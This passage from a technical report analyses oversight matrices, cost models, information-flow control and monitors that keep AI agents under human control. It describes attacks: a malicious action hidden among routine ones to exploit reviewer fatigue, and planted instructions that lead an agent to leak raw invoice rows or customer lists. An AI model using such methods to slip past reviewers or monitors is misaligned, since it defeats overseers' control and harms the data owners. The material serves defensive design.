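| RMACD Framework | Operation and data classification | Read, move, add, change, delete | Six | Riskier operations and more sensitive data need more oversight |
| Security-team matrix | Class of action within a workflow | Read, write, send, spend, delete | Five | Mistakes differ in cost and reversibility |
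| AWS scoping matrix | Agency and autonomy of the whole agent | Read-only, or able to make changes | Four | More independent agents need stronger controls |
| Huang | Powers and independence of the whole agent | Read, write, or both | Three | Powers and independence create different risks |
| AWS oversight tiers | Impact and reversibility | No fixed list | Three | Uniform oversight is too slow or too weak |
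| UT Austin | Consequence and reversibility | Observe, edit locally, edit shared drafts, affect outsiders, destroy | Five | Oversight should match the impact |
| IMDA | Factors affecting harm and likelihood | Read or write, with examples of irreversible actions | Four | People can't continuously oversee every workflow |
| Malik and colleagues | Type of actor and service | Read or write | Three | Agents behave less predictably than ordinary programs |
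| Thareja and colleagues | Type and location of action | Read, edit, run commands, submit workflows | Three | Autonomy must follow evidence |

These designers agree that reading generally needs less oversight than changing things. Most also want a person involved before an agent does something serious that nobody can undo. This agreement is evidence of shared professional judgment, but it is weaker evidence than nine separate opinions would be, because the nine schemes are not independent. Huang started from AWS's scopes, for example, and the security-team matrix borrowed its levels from self-driving cars, as others had before it.

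The agreement doesn't show that the tables reduce harm. Testing that would require comparing losses or errors among similar agents with and without a table. The figures from the two systems in use cover blocked requests and completed computations. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the saving came from replacing its old ticketing software.

### Sensitivity or reversibility

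Data sensitivity is a convenient second axis because many organisations already label their data, and an enforcement point can look up a label quickly. When Stanford University extended its risk tiers to agents, it kept data sensitivity as a factor and added the agent's actions and autonomy.

Supporters of reversibility focus on the damage an action can do. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action that depends on what the tool does and what it takes to reverse it in practice, so a manager's approval doesn't make a deletion easier to undo. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adds blast radius, or how much an agent could affect if it fails. It argues that detecting a harm afterwards is not enough if the harm is both irreversible and too large for the organisation to accept. In those cases, the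 agent must either lack permission for the action or pass it to a separate process that doesn't use an agent.

Files don't carry labels for reversibility or blast radius. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) bases the risk tier on the details of each call as well as the tool. A call that deletes records matching a narrow filter can be in a lower tier than a call to the same tool without a filter. An enforcement point would therefore have to inspect the details of every call, which is harder than looking up a label.

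*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage server software, uses the environment as its second axis. An ordinary change is automatic in development, triggers a notification in staging and needs approval in production. Deletion needs approval in development and staging and is prohibited in production. The scheme is easy to enforce because software can usually detect its environment, but it treats everything in production as equally important.

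Sensitivity and reversibility each distinguish cases that the other doesn't. If an agent emails a price list to one person and health records to another, it can't recall either message, so a scheme based only on reversibility would assign both the same level of oversight. If it deletes two confidential files and only one has a backup, a scheme based only on sensitivity would assign both deletions the same level. In a table with rows for operations, the rows already partly reflect reversibility, so sensitivity is the more informative second axis. The company should then set stricter levels for individual tools whose effects it can't reverse.

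### Whether sending and spending need their own rows

In RMACD's table, a company could count sending a public price list as adding public data, which requires only a notification. The agent could then email wrong prices to 5,000 customers before anyone noticed. The security-team matrix has a separate class for sending because nobody can unsend a message. It also has one for spending because an agent can use up a budget before anyone looks.

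*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) gives a more technical reason for making sending a separate permission. Each of its 15 permissions must match a type of credential that a company can issue. Reading email and sending it outside the company are separate permissions, so the company can withhold the sending credential from an agent that only needs to read. The email system itself will then reject any message the agent tries to send.

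Schemes based on consequences can work without a separate row for sending. UT Austin puts emails and published grades in the same tier because both affect other people. *Do I Need the Cloud?* ranks an external email above a saved draft, and puts sharing a file with an outsider in the same tier as the email. A table with a send row could miss the file sharing if staff had registered the sharing tool as a change rather than a send.

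Stanford University requires human approval for external communications and spending, so a scheme can protect these actions without giving them rows of their own. It would still be worth it for a company using RMACD's table to add a send row, as long as the row covers every way data can reach outsiders.

A limit on the amount is a better way to control spending than requiring approval for every small purchase, which would be tedious. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* sets a spending budget for each agent and session. In another of IMDA's case studies, the Hong Kong company Terminal 3 gives its payroll agent a new authorisation each month that caps the total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks any action outside that authorisation.

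### Three levels or six

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes nearly the same three tiers as AWS: run and log, notify, or wait for approval. Three tiers are easy for staff to remember and leave fewer borderline cases to argue about. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) explains that grading too coarsely blocks safe actions, while grading too finely makes the classification a burden to maintain.

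AWS and Dayos both use three tiers, but AWS's strictest tier lets an agent act after approval, while Dayos's keeps the agent away from the task. A company using AWS's tiers would therefore need a separate way to prohibit actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework* describes one, in which the system checks a list of prohibited actions first, then a list of automatic ones, and sends everything else to a person.

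If a company reduced RMACD to AWS's three tiers plus a prohibited level, it would mainly lose the distinction between ordinary and elevated approval. A small firm where one administrator grants both could manage without that distinction.

### One table or many

A single table for the whole organisation makes it easier to treat similar actions consistently, and staff need to learn only one set of rules. But the same action can have different consequences in different workflows. For example, stopping a frozen web server loses nothing important, but stopping a suspicious program may destroy the only evidence of an attack. The security-team matrix can give these two actions different levels because each workflow has its own row.

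Malik and colleagues have each team write the access rules for the tools it owns, while central rules that the teams can't override set minimum standards. After the change from central control, the median time to change a policy fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between policies fell from 8.2 to 1.4 a month. The system was also maturing during that period, so the new arrangement may not explain the whole improvement. Malik and colleagues also warn that some tool teams may lack the security expertise to write good rules.

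Tencent, another of IMDA's case studies, lets users and organisations choose default permissions for each project in its coding agent. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. Permanent permission reduces interruptions, but it can remain in force after the circumstances that justified it have changed. The software can therefore ask for approval again if a later command looks suspicious.

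An agent that works under several tables can also end up with the broadest permissions from each. If it may delete files in one workflow but not another, it needs a separate identity for each so that the enforcement point applies the right rules. A sensible compromise is one organisation-wide table of minimum oversight levels, with stricter levels for workflows that need them. Any exception below the minimum should have an expiry date and a named person responsible for it.

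### The case for writing the table down

A written table lets managers, engineers and auditors see and question decisions about what an agent may do. Without one, a manager has to piece those decisions together from software settings and colleagues' memories. Malik and colleagues found that policies tool teams could read and reason about worked better than opaque ones.

Investigators can also judge an agent's actions against a written table. AWS recommends logging each oversight decision with the reviewer's identity, the reason and the time. If an agent deletes the wrong account, investigators can use the table and the log to tell whether the agent broke the rules, an approver made a mistake or the rules were too loose. If each row has a named owner, that person is clearly responsible for correcting the rule. These benefits don't depend on the number of rows or levels.

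The written table can differ from what the software enforces, especially after someone changes a tool or its credentials. In its guidance on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions before deployment to check that the controls stop them. A company could repeat the test after every significant change, using a test agent and copies of its data.

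## Theory: how to choose a level for a cell

A company that adapts one of these tables has to choose a level for every cell. A reasonable method is to estimate the average cost of each level and pick the cheapest. The model below illustrates this with invented numbers and doesn't come from any of the published schemes.

### Comparing expected costs

The model needs eight quantities:

- h, the chance that a proposed action is harmful
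- L, the loss if a harmful action goes ahead
- n, the cost of sending and reading a notice
- r, the share of the loss that staff can recover after a prompt notice
- w, the cost of a review, including the delay
- d, the catch rate, or the share of harmful actions that the approver stops
- f, the chance that the approver refuses a harmless action
- V, the value of a harmless action

| Level | Expected cost per action |
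|---|---|
| Automatic | hL |
| Notification | n + h(1 − r)L |
| Approval | w + h(1 − d)L + (1 − h)fV |
| Prohibited | (1 − h)V |

Approval takes the reviewer's time, lets through the harmful actions that the reviewer misses, and sometimes blocks useful work. Prohibition stops all the harm but also loses the value of every harmless action. Logging works like a notice that takes little effort but arrives late, and its r is low unless somebody reads the log soon.

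Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's requests to delete a file is harmful, a wrong deletion costs $10,000, a review costs $2, and the approver never refuses a harmless request. Automatic deletion then costs an average of $10 per request. An approver who catches 90% of the harmful requests reduces this to $3, with $2 for the review and $1 for the harm that gets through. If the approver catches 13.6%, the rate for human approvers in one experiment, the average is $10.64, which is more than automatic deletion costs.

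Approval is cheaper than automatic action when dhL > w + (1 − h)fV. In this example, the approver has to catch more than 20% of harmful requests. If the approver also refuses 2% of harmless requests worth $50 each, the refusals add about $1 per request, and the approver has to catch more than 30%.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a robot that can either attempt a repair or ask a person first. It assumes that the person's answer is right 80% of the time, uninformative 15% and wrong 5%. A robot that diagnoses its fault correctly 40% of the time has an expected loss of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80% accuracy, the expected loss is 3.0 if it acts and 4.8 if it asks, so it should act. At the highest penalty for asking in the comparison, asking was never worthwhile. By the same logic, two companies with identical agents could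 sensibly choose different levels if one has much slower reviewers.

Povey points out in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* that security systems rarely consider the risks of not granting access. In the model, V represents that risk. It should include only what the company loses by keeping the agent away from the task. If an employee can do the job by hand for an extra $50, V is $50, even if the job is worth thousands.

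The model can produce a whole row of a matrix. Suppose a harmful change costs $100 for public data, $1,000 for internal data, $10,000 for confidential data and $1 million for restricted data. A notice costs 10 cents and recovers half the loss. V is $50, the approver catches 90% of harmful changes, and the other numbers stay the same.

| | Public | Internal | Confidential | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
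| Automatic | **$0.10** | $1.00 | $10.00 | $1,000.00 |
| Notification | $0.15 | **$0.60** | $5.10 | $500.10 |
| Approval | $2.01 | $2.10 | **$3.00** | $102.00 |
| Prohibited | $49.95 | $49.95 | $49.95 | **$49.95** |

The cheapest level, in bold, rises from automatic to prohibited as the data become more sensitive. This supports the general pattern of RMACD's rows, though different numbers would change the points at which the level rises. For example, if the change to restricted data were worth $500 to the company, approval would be cheaper than prohibition.

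*CATWAY* (2026) derives a similar three-way choice for robots, which can execute a command, ask about it or refuse it. Under the penalties the paper uses, a robot that is sure a command is either clear or unsafe should execute it only if the chance that it is unsafe is below 1 in 19.

### When a notice is enough

Compared with automatic action, a notice saves rhL − n, while approval saves dhL − w if the approver never refuses a harmless action. Here r has the same role as d, but the recovery happens after the action. If a deleted file has a backup and staff can recover 80% of the loss, notification costs $2.10 in the $10,000 example, against $3 for approval. This holds only if somebody reads the notice before the backup expires.

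Lampson's *Retroactive Security* argues for dealing with breaches afterwards instead of trying to prevent them all. He observes that the financial system is secure mainly because almost any transaction can be undone, and that burglars stay away because they fear jail. Only the first reason applies to agents. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) notes that real-world consequences don't deter an agent, so a notice has to lead to a repair.

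Notification is therefore a weak safeguard for reading restricted data, where RMACD requires it. Nobody can recall health records once they have reached an outsider, so r is close to zero. With r = 0, notification costs $10.10 in the example, 10 cents more than letting the agent read without notifying anyone.

In some cases, a notice sent after a read can still limit the harm. If the agent has read an encryption key, the company may prevent most of the loss by replacing the key quickly. A notice about the first suspicious read can also let the company stop the agent before it makes many more. The data may still be inside the company when the notice arrives, though an agent can send a file within seconds of opening it.

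Requiring approval for every restricted read would suit an agent that rarely makes them. It would be impractical for an agent that makes thousands, and each read probably has only a tiny chance of causing harm. If that chance is one in a million and the harm would cost $10,000, the expected loss per read is one cent, so even a notice costing 10 cents would cost more than it could save. It would make more sense to let this agent read freely and require approval before it sends anything out.

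### What elevated approval has to add

Elevated approval is worth its extra cost when (d₂ − d₁)hL > w₂ − w₁, where subscript 1 means ordinary approval and 2 means elevated approval. In the $10,000 example, an ordinary approver who catches 90% leaves $1 of expected harm. A perfect senior approver could save only that $1 and would almost certainly cost more. With a possible loss of $1 million, the ordinary approver leaves $100 of expected harm, and a senior approver who halves it saves $50 per request.

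Requiring two approvers can help more than requiring one senior approver. If each catches 90% of bad requests and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 99%. But if both read the same misleading summary, or the second trusts the first, the second review adds little. Even with independent mistakes, two approvers who each catch 13.6% would together catch only about 25%.

The second approver should know something relevant that the first doesn't, such as a legal duty to keep a file. Higher rank alone doesn't raise the catch rate, because a manager may know less about a file than the administrator who looks after it. AWS recommends that review requests include an impact assessment, the history of the agent's actions, and the agent's reasoning. The first two would help a second approver form a separate judgment, but the agent's reasoning could mislead both approvers in the same way.

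AWS also recommends passing a request to a secondary reviewer when the first doesn't respond in time. This reduces w by shortening the delay. But the request still gets only one review, so it shouldn't count as elevated approval.

### How prompts in one cell affect the others

So far, the model has treated d as fixed, but an approver who has just answered 100 trivial requests may read the next one less carefully. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. A level that looks sensible for one cell can therefore reduce the protection in all the others.

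*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this effect using 125 coding-agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. The simulated reviewer catches everything up to a set capacity, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

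These figures follow from the assumed fatigue, which Turan did not measure in people. The simulation also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes mistakes, though real ones do. It shows that more review can make a system less safe, but a company can't use it to find the point at which that starts to happen.

Turan's formula gives a rough estimate of what the support agent's tickets might cost. Under the RMACD table, the agent made 111 approval requests a day, 100 of them to open tickets. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would have an average catch rate of about 52% over the day. If the other 11 requests each carry an expected loss of $10 and are spread evenly through the day, each costs about $6.80 instead of $2. The tickets therefore add about $53 a day in missed harm, on top of the $200 spent reviewing them.

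An attacker can also exploit reviewers' fatigue by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. In Turan's simulation of this attack, when the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 routine actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When the system sent 26%, the attack failed with fewer than about 100 routine actions.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which also assumes fatigue, concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones matter. A company could rank its cells by expected loss, hL, and assign approval from the top down until it has used up its approvers' attention.

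If the company requires approval in too many cells, users may turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that some users let their agents do everything without asking because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. The catch rate then falls to zero in every cell, including those where approval was clearly worthwhile.

Too little review can also make actions more dangerous, because an agent may build on its own unchecked mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a conceptual model of how many actions to review. When the expected harm per action is about a third of the review cost, the optimum is to leave 78% of actions unreviewed. That share falls to 8% when the expected harm is 80% of the review cost, and to zero when it exceeds the review cost. The model doesn't account for reviewers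 who miss things or get tired, so the modeled optimum probably involves too much review for high-stakes agents with many actions.

### Risk-adaptive access control

Security researchers proposed setting access by estimated risk long before companies had AI agents. NIST's glossary entry *Risk Adaptive (Adaptable) Access Control* describes a system that grants access based on a user's identity, the mission's needs and the level of security risk. Du and colleagues trace the idea to a 2004 report by JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government.

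The early work was about sharing secrets. McGraw (2009), in *Risk Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, a presentation from the US National Security Agency, asks whether accomplishing a mission is more important than preserving the security controls on information. A concept paper with nearly the same title, *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, gives the example of troops under heavy fire who need a piece of intelligence whatever the risk of a leak. Its proposed system first computes the risk of granting access. If the risk is acceptable, the system checks whether policy also requires a need for the information. If the risk is too high, it checks whether policy lets an urgent need override that risk. An urgent need corresponds to a high V in the expected-cost model.

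Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, turned the idea into formulas and a prototype at IBM. They define risk as the probability of damage times the value of the damage, which equals hL. Fuzzy MLS places each request on a scale of risk with a soft boundary and a higher, hard boundary. It allows requests below the soft boundary, denies those above the hard one, and allows those in between with precautions such as closer auditing or running the user's program in isolation.

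Ordinary multilevel security treats a person as certain to leak a document above their clearance and certain not to leak one at or below it. Fuzzy MLS instead uses a probability of leaking that rises gradually. It first computes a "temptation index" T from two numbers, the person's clearance s and the document's sensitivity o. With the sample settings of Cheng and colleagues, T = 10^(o − s) / (11 − o), and the probability of a deliberate leak is 1 / (1 + e^(3 − T)).

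Each sensitivity level stands for a tenfold increase in loss, so if the unit is a dollar, leaking a document with sensitivity 5 costs $100,000. Suppose the organisation sets the soft boundary at $10,000 and the hard boundary at $50,000.

| Reader's clearance | Temptation index | Probability of a leak | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 5.6% | $5,600 | Allow |
| 4 | 1.67 | 20.9% | $20,900 | Allow with precautions |
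| 3 | 16.7 | Nearly 100% | Nearly $100,000 | Deny |

The full method adds the probability of an accidental leak, which depends on how much the person needs the information. Cheng and colleagues also propose giving each user a risk budget. The reader with clearance 4 would pay $10,900 from that budget, the amount by which the risk exceeds the soft boundary. The budget caps the total risk each person can take, without requiring anyone to approve every exception.

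Like a tiered matrix, Fuzzy MLS allows several answers between yes and no. But Cheng and colleagues wanted to avoid slow human approvals, so the middle of their scale relies mostly on automatic precautions, while the middle of RMACD's scale relies mostly on people. They also applied the flexible rules only to human readers. Programs in the prototype, a category that would include AI agents, had to follow strict rules that never let them read above their level.

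The approach has had little practical use. According to Du and colleagues, the early work remained largely conceptual. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in production as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked users for approval at run time and none used risk-adaptive screening.

### Computed scores and fixed cells

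*Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control*, a 2025 paper by Fleming, Kundu and Kompella of Cisco, proposes using a language model to compute the risk of an agent's task. Each tool has a risk score, which can come from data classification labels. The model plans the permissions the task needs, takes the highest risk score among the tools and estimates its own uncertainty. If the risk score or the uncertainty exceeds its threshold, a security officer must review the plan.

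In one example, an agent wants to isolate a hacked database and restore a backup. The firewall tool scores 9.5 out of 10, above the threshold of 8.0, and the model's uncertainty is 0.75, above the threshold of 0.6, so the request goes to a person. Another request, to count new sales leads and post the total, scores 3.0 with an uncertainty of 0.10 and goes ahead. The examples explain the design but don't test whether the scores are right.

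A computed score can be more precise than a cell because it can account for details. For example, it could rate deleting one temporary file below deleting a whole folder, even if both contain internal data. But the extra detail helps only if the score is accurate. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) tested several methods on a benchmark of attacks on agents, using the older model GPT-4o. Its own method missed 4% of risky cases but flagged 37% of harmless ones.

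Those error rates would make the score useful for choosing which actions a person reviews, but a poor basis for blocking them. In the $10,000 example with V = $50, blocking every flagged action would cost about $18.70 per request, mostly from lost work, compared with $10 for automatic action. Sending flagged actions to an approver who catches 90% would cost about $2.10, compared with $3 for reviewing everything. These estimates leave out the cost of computing the score and assume that the benchmark's error rates hold in ordinary use.

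Fixed cells are more predictable than scores from a language model. Staff can look up a cell before they give an agent a task, whereas a score may change with the wording of the request, and an attacker may try to manipulate it. Fleming and colleagues list defences against such manipulation as future work, along with ensuring that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

An auditor can also check a fixed cell without special tools. To check a computed score, the auditor needs the inputs, the formula and the version of any model involved. *CARE* (2026), a system that checks agents' commands, makes this easier by adding up weighted risk signals and comparing the total with two fixed cut-offs that separate allowing, warning and denying. It describes the total as an auditable heuristic, not a probability. Fleming and colleagues would log each goal, plan, risk score and uncertainty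 estimate, which would preserve the model's conclusions but not necessarily the reasons for them.

Tests of RATION, a system by Du and colleagues, suggest that simple limits provide much of the protection against attacks. RATION combines limits taken from the user's request, such as permitted email recipients, with a list of permitted tools and thresholds for unusual activity. On one benchmark, the limits from the request cut successful attacks from 53.7% to 9.1%. The tool list cut them to 5.9%, and the activity thresholds cut them to 1.4%, though the agent completed fewer tasks with the thresholds. On part of another benchmark, the thresholds didn't reduce attacks further.

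A company can combine the two approaches by using the table to set minimum levels and letting a score raise but never lower them. A faulty or manipulated score could then cause unnecessary reviews or fail to add a needed one, but it couldn't remove a review that the table requires.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

Companies rarely know h or L, which is the main objection to this approach. Harmful actions are uncommon, so a new agent may run for months before there are enough cases to estimate h. The loss from a leak depends on who finds the data and what they do with it. People may also disagree about which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one rated only 45 safe.

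Cheng and colleagues answered this objection by writing, "All access control policies and decisions are guesses." A table without numbers still implies some. If a review costs $2 and catches 90% of harm, requiring approval is worth the money only if the expected loss is above $2.22. RMACD requires approval for opening an internal ticket. If a bad ticket costs at most $50 to sort out, this level implies that more than one ticket in 23 is harmful. Few IT managers would believe that, so the calculation shows that the cell is questionable even though nobody knows the true rate.

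The estimates often don't need to be precise. With a possible loss of $10,000, the same approver is worth having if more than one action in 4,500 is harmful. A manager who thinks the rate is somewhere between one in 100 and one in 1,000 can require approval without narrowing the estimate further. If the plausible range includes one in 4,500, the company should collect better evidence or choose the more cautious level for a trial period.

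The same calculation can account for uncertain labels. *Risk Based Access Control with Uncertain and Time-Dependent Sensitivity* (Clark, Tapiador and colleagues, 2010) extends Fuzzy MLS to labels that may be wrong or change over time. Suppose a file labeled confidential has a 10% chance of really being restricted, and the loss from a harmful change is again $10,000 for a confidential file and $1 million for a restricted one. The expected loss from a harmful change is then $109,000, nearly eleven times the loss if the label were correct.

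Average costs are a poor guide when a single loss could destroy the company. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion has an average cost of only $1,000, but a firm worth $50 million couldn't absorb the loss. L also has to include harm to customers and patients, who don't share in the savings from faster work. Where the law requires a human decision, a person has to make it even if automatic action has a lower average cost.

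## Theory: what single cells miss when actions combine

Like an estimate of the harm one action might do, a cell in the RMACD table doesn't account for what the agent did beforehand. Suppose an agent opens a confidential list of customers, which the table allows with a log entry. It then creates a file labeled public and writes the list into it, which the table allows with a notification. The list is now public without anyone having agreed to publish it, even though moving the original file would have required approval.

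Restricted data can leak the same way. Reading a restricted file and adding a public one each require only a notification, so staff would receive two notices about events that look routine.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) uses the term "compositional authorization failure" for a sequence of actions that breaks a policy even though each action passes its own check and no single step is at fault. The usual safeguard for agents misses these failures because it inspects each tool call in isolation.

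In the example, the new file got the wrong label. Label propagation gives new data the highest sensitivity of the data they came from, or c(new) = max(c₁, …, cₙ). A file made from a confidential list and a public template is then confidential, and M(add, confidential) is elevated approval. The table doesn't have to change. The RMACD Framework leaves each company to connect the table to its own agent software, and a company could add propagation there.

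That software would have to determine what went into the file, which is hard when a language model wrote it. Everything the agent has read is in the model's input, and any of it may affect the output. It is safest to assume that anything an agent writes could contain anything it read earlier in the session.

### Bell and LaPadula, and Biba

Researchers working for the US military faced this problem in the early 1970s. In David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula's model, every file and every running program has a secrecy level. A program may not read a file above its own level or write to a file below it. The ban on writing down stops a program at the secret level from putting even a lunch menu in an unclassified file, because the system can't distinguish harmless text from secrets.

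The two rules together cover sequences of any length. Suppose information passes from file a to file b through a program at level s. The program can read a only if a ≤ s, and it can write to b only if s ≤ b, so a ≤ b. If another program carries the information on to file c, the same argument gives b ≤ c, so a ≤ c. As long as nobody lowers a label, the information cannot reach a less secret file.

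No such argument works for the RMACD table, because M(add, public) depends on the new file's label and not on what the agent has read. Within the table, a company could close this gap only by requiring approval for every public addition, most of which are harmless. *Parallax* (2026), which presents an agent design that builds on Bell and LaPadula's model, similarly argues that validating actions one at a time misses attacks in which an action is harmful because of its content rather than its type.

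Bell and LaPadula's rules don't protect accuracy, because a program at a low level may write upwards and could fill a secret file with nonsense. Kenneth Biba's 1977 model reverses the rules to protect integrity. Its levels rank trustworthiness, and a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to data more trustworthy than itself.

Biba's rules are relevant to prompt injection. An agent that has read a stranger's email has taken in untrustworthy data, so it shouldn't then change the payroll, whether or not anyone can spot an instruction hidden in the email. RMACD's columns measure how sensitive data is but not how trustworthy its source is, so a payroll change gets the same level whether the idea came from the finance director or the stranger.

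Fixed levels would work badly for most agents, because an agent cleared for confidential data could never write a public notice, even if it had read nothing confidential. Agent designs therefore usually let the level start low and rise as the agent reads more sensitive data.

### FIDES and CaMeL

Information-flow control methods attach labels to data, carry the labels along as programs use the data, and check them before the data have an effect. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that does this for agents. Each message, tool call, tool argument and tool result carries two labels. One marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read them. Anything made from an untrusted input is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob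 and Carol may read a summary of both.

FIDES checks these labels before a tool runs. Its integrity policy allows a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if everything that influenced the action was trusted. Its confidentiality policy allows a message to go out only if every recipient may read the contents. The confidentiality policy would stop the agent from publishing the customer list, whatever label the agent gave the new file.

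If the model read everything directly, a single untrusted email would block most of its later actions. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted results out of the model's sight. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague:

1. The agent fetches the emails, and FIDES stores them in a variable. The main model sees only the variable's name.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes a summary into another variable.
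3. The main model sends that variable to the colleague without reading it.

A malicious email could still spoil the summary, but it couldn't change the recipient. Sometimes the main model needs information from an email, such as whether it proposes a meeting. The second model can then return only yes or no, so a planted instruction has almost no way to reach the main model.

CaMeL, a related system, also separates planning from the handling of data. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports that CaMeL's interpreter tracks which values each result depends on and checks policies at every tool call. CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return, whereas the model in FIDES may inspect a variable but is then more tightly restricted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the interpreter runs plans written in a subset of Python, and that some features of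 the language make strong guarantees about information flow difficult.

FIDES controls direct flows of data but not everything an outsider could infer. If an agent books a specialist only for patients whose test was positive, the booking reveals the result even though it contains no test data. *Local Allow, Global Deny* discusses related policies that forbid an agent's disclosures from depending on information outside its declared purpose. Checking such a policy requires comparing runs where the agent has that information with runs where it doesn't, so monitoring a single run can't be enough.

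### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking the agent.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
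| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In a separate test with planted instructions, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks, and none succeeded against either agent with checks. The policy is meant to block some of the lost tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which an integrity rule is designed to prevent.

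Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object to this way of counting in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. The unprotected agent looks better partly because the count leaves out the human approvals it would need in practice. Using the model o3-mini, they counted the approvals each agent needed across the AgentDojo tasks it completed. An ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action needed about 48. Basic flow control reduced this to 32 and FIDES to 19, with similar completion rates.

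They also let the user endorse a piece of data once instead of approving each action that follows from it. If a harmless email lists ten tasks for the agent, the user can declare the email trustworthy and answer one question instead of ten. They chose not to offer this shortcut for secrecy, because whether it is right to release private information depends on the situation.

The newest figures come from *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), which applied flow control to an agent's command line and tested it with GPT-6.2 Sol. The comparison agent asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe.

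| | Office tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Command-line tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison agent | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Crude labels | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| FLOWSH | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

The crude version treated all output from the command line as both untrusted and confidential. On command-line tasks, it completed as many as FLOWSH but needed over twenty times as many approvals, so most of the reduction in approvals there came from accurate labels. FLOWSH gets these labels by recording which files and websites each command opens. FLOWSH took 17% to 34% longer than the comparison agent on completed tasks.

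These results assume an approver who never makes a mistake. When nobody was available to approve anything, FLOWSH's completion rate for office tasks fell to 58.8%. It completed all 24 runs that didn't combine untrusted data with confidential data, but only 6 of the 27 that did.

FLOWSH's test policy also made an exception that let confidential data go anywhere if nothing untrusted had influenced the agent, on the theory that such a release is probably intentional. The policy would still stop a planted instruction from getting the customer list published, but it would not stop an agent from publishing the list by mistake. Kim and colleagues note that a company can remove the exception if it accepts more approval requests.

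### Cumulative authorisation failure

Labels are too coarse for many of the limits users set. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an external auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and the file name is unremarkable.

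In a cumulative authorisation failure, a permitted action completes a workflow that the user prohibited. A local violation, such as a payment to a banned recipient, is visible in the call itself, but detecting a cumulative one requires relating the call to earlier events.

Their monitor keeps a record of each tool call and its effects, without relying on the agent's own account. From this it builds a lineage for every file, the set of sources the file may derive from. If the agent makes file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, then

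L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ).

The new file's lineage includes all its inputs and their sources, whether or not the agent copied anything from them. This works like label propagation, but it records every source instead of only the highest sensitivity class. Lineage alone can't resolve the auditor's case, because the permitted totals also derive from the raw rows. The monitor also has to consider how the agent made the file.

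Before a consequential action, the monitor works out the combined effect and returns one of three verdicts:

- **Unknown**, if the record is too incomplete to judge the action.
- **Violation**, if the effect would break the user's policy.
- **Allowed**, in all other cases.

Completeness comes first, so the monitor never treats a gap in the record as permission.

Hossain and colleagues tested an approval screen with 80 people and separately tested the monitor designed to supply its evidence. Of the 120 points at which an action would have broken the policy, the monitor flagged 107 (89.2%), wrongly allowed seven, and returned "unknown" for six. It detected 95.0% of local violations and 86.2% of cumulative ones. Detection of cumulative violations fell to 60.0% when they removed the lineage links. It fell to 20.0% when they removed the monitor's memory of earlier events, which left it in much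 the same position as a single cell.

When the monitor was allowed to block actions, including those it marked unknown, unsafe effects fell from 43.3% of 120 attacked runs to 5.0% for an agent running on Llama-3.1-8B. The number of harmless runs it completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. Results for a second small model were similar.

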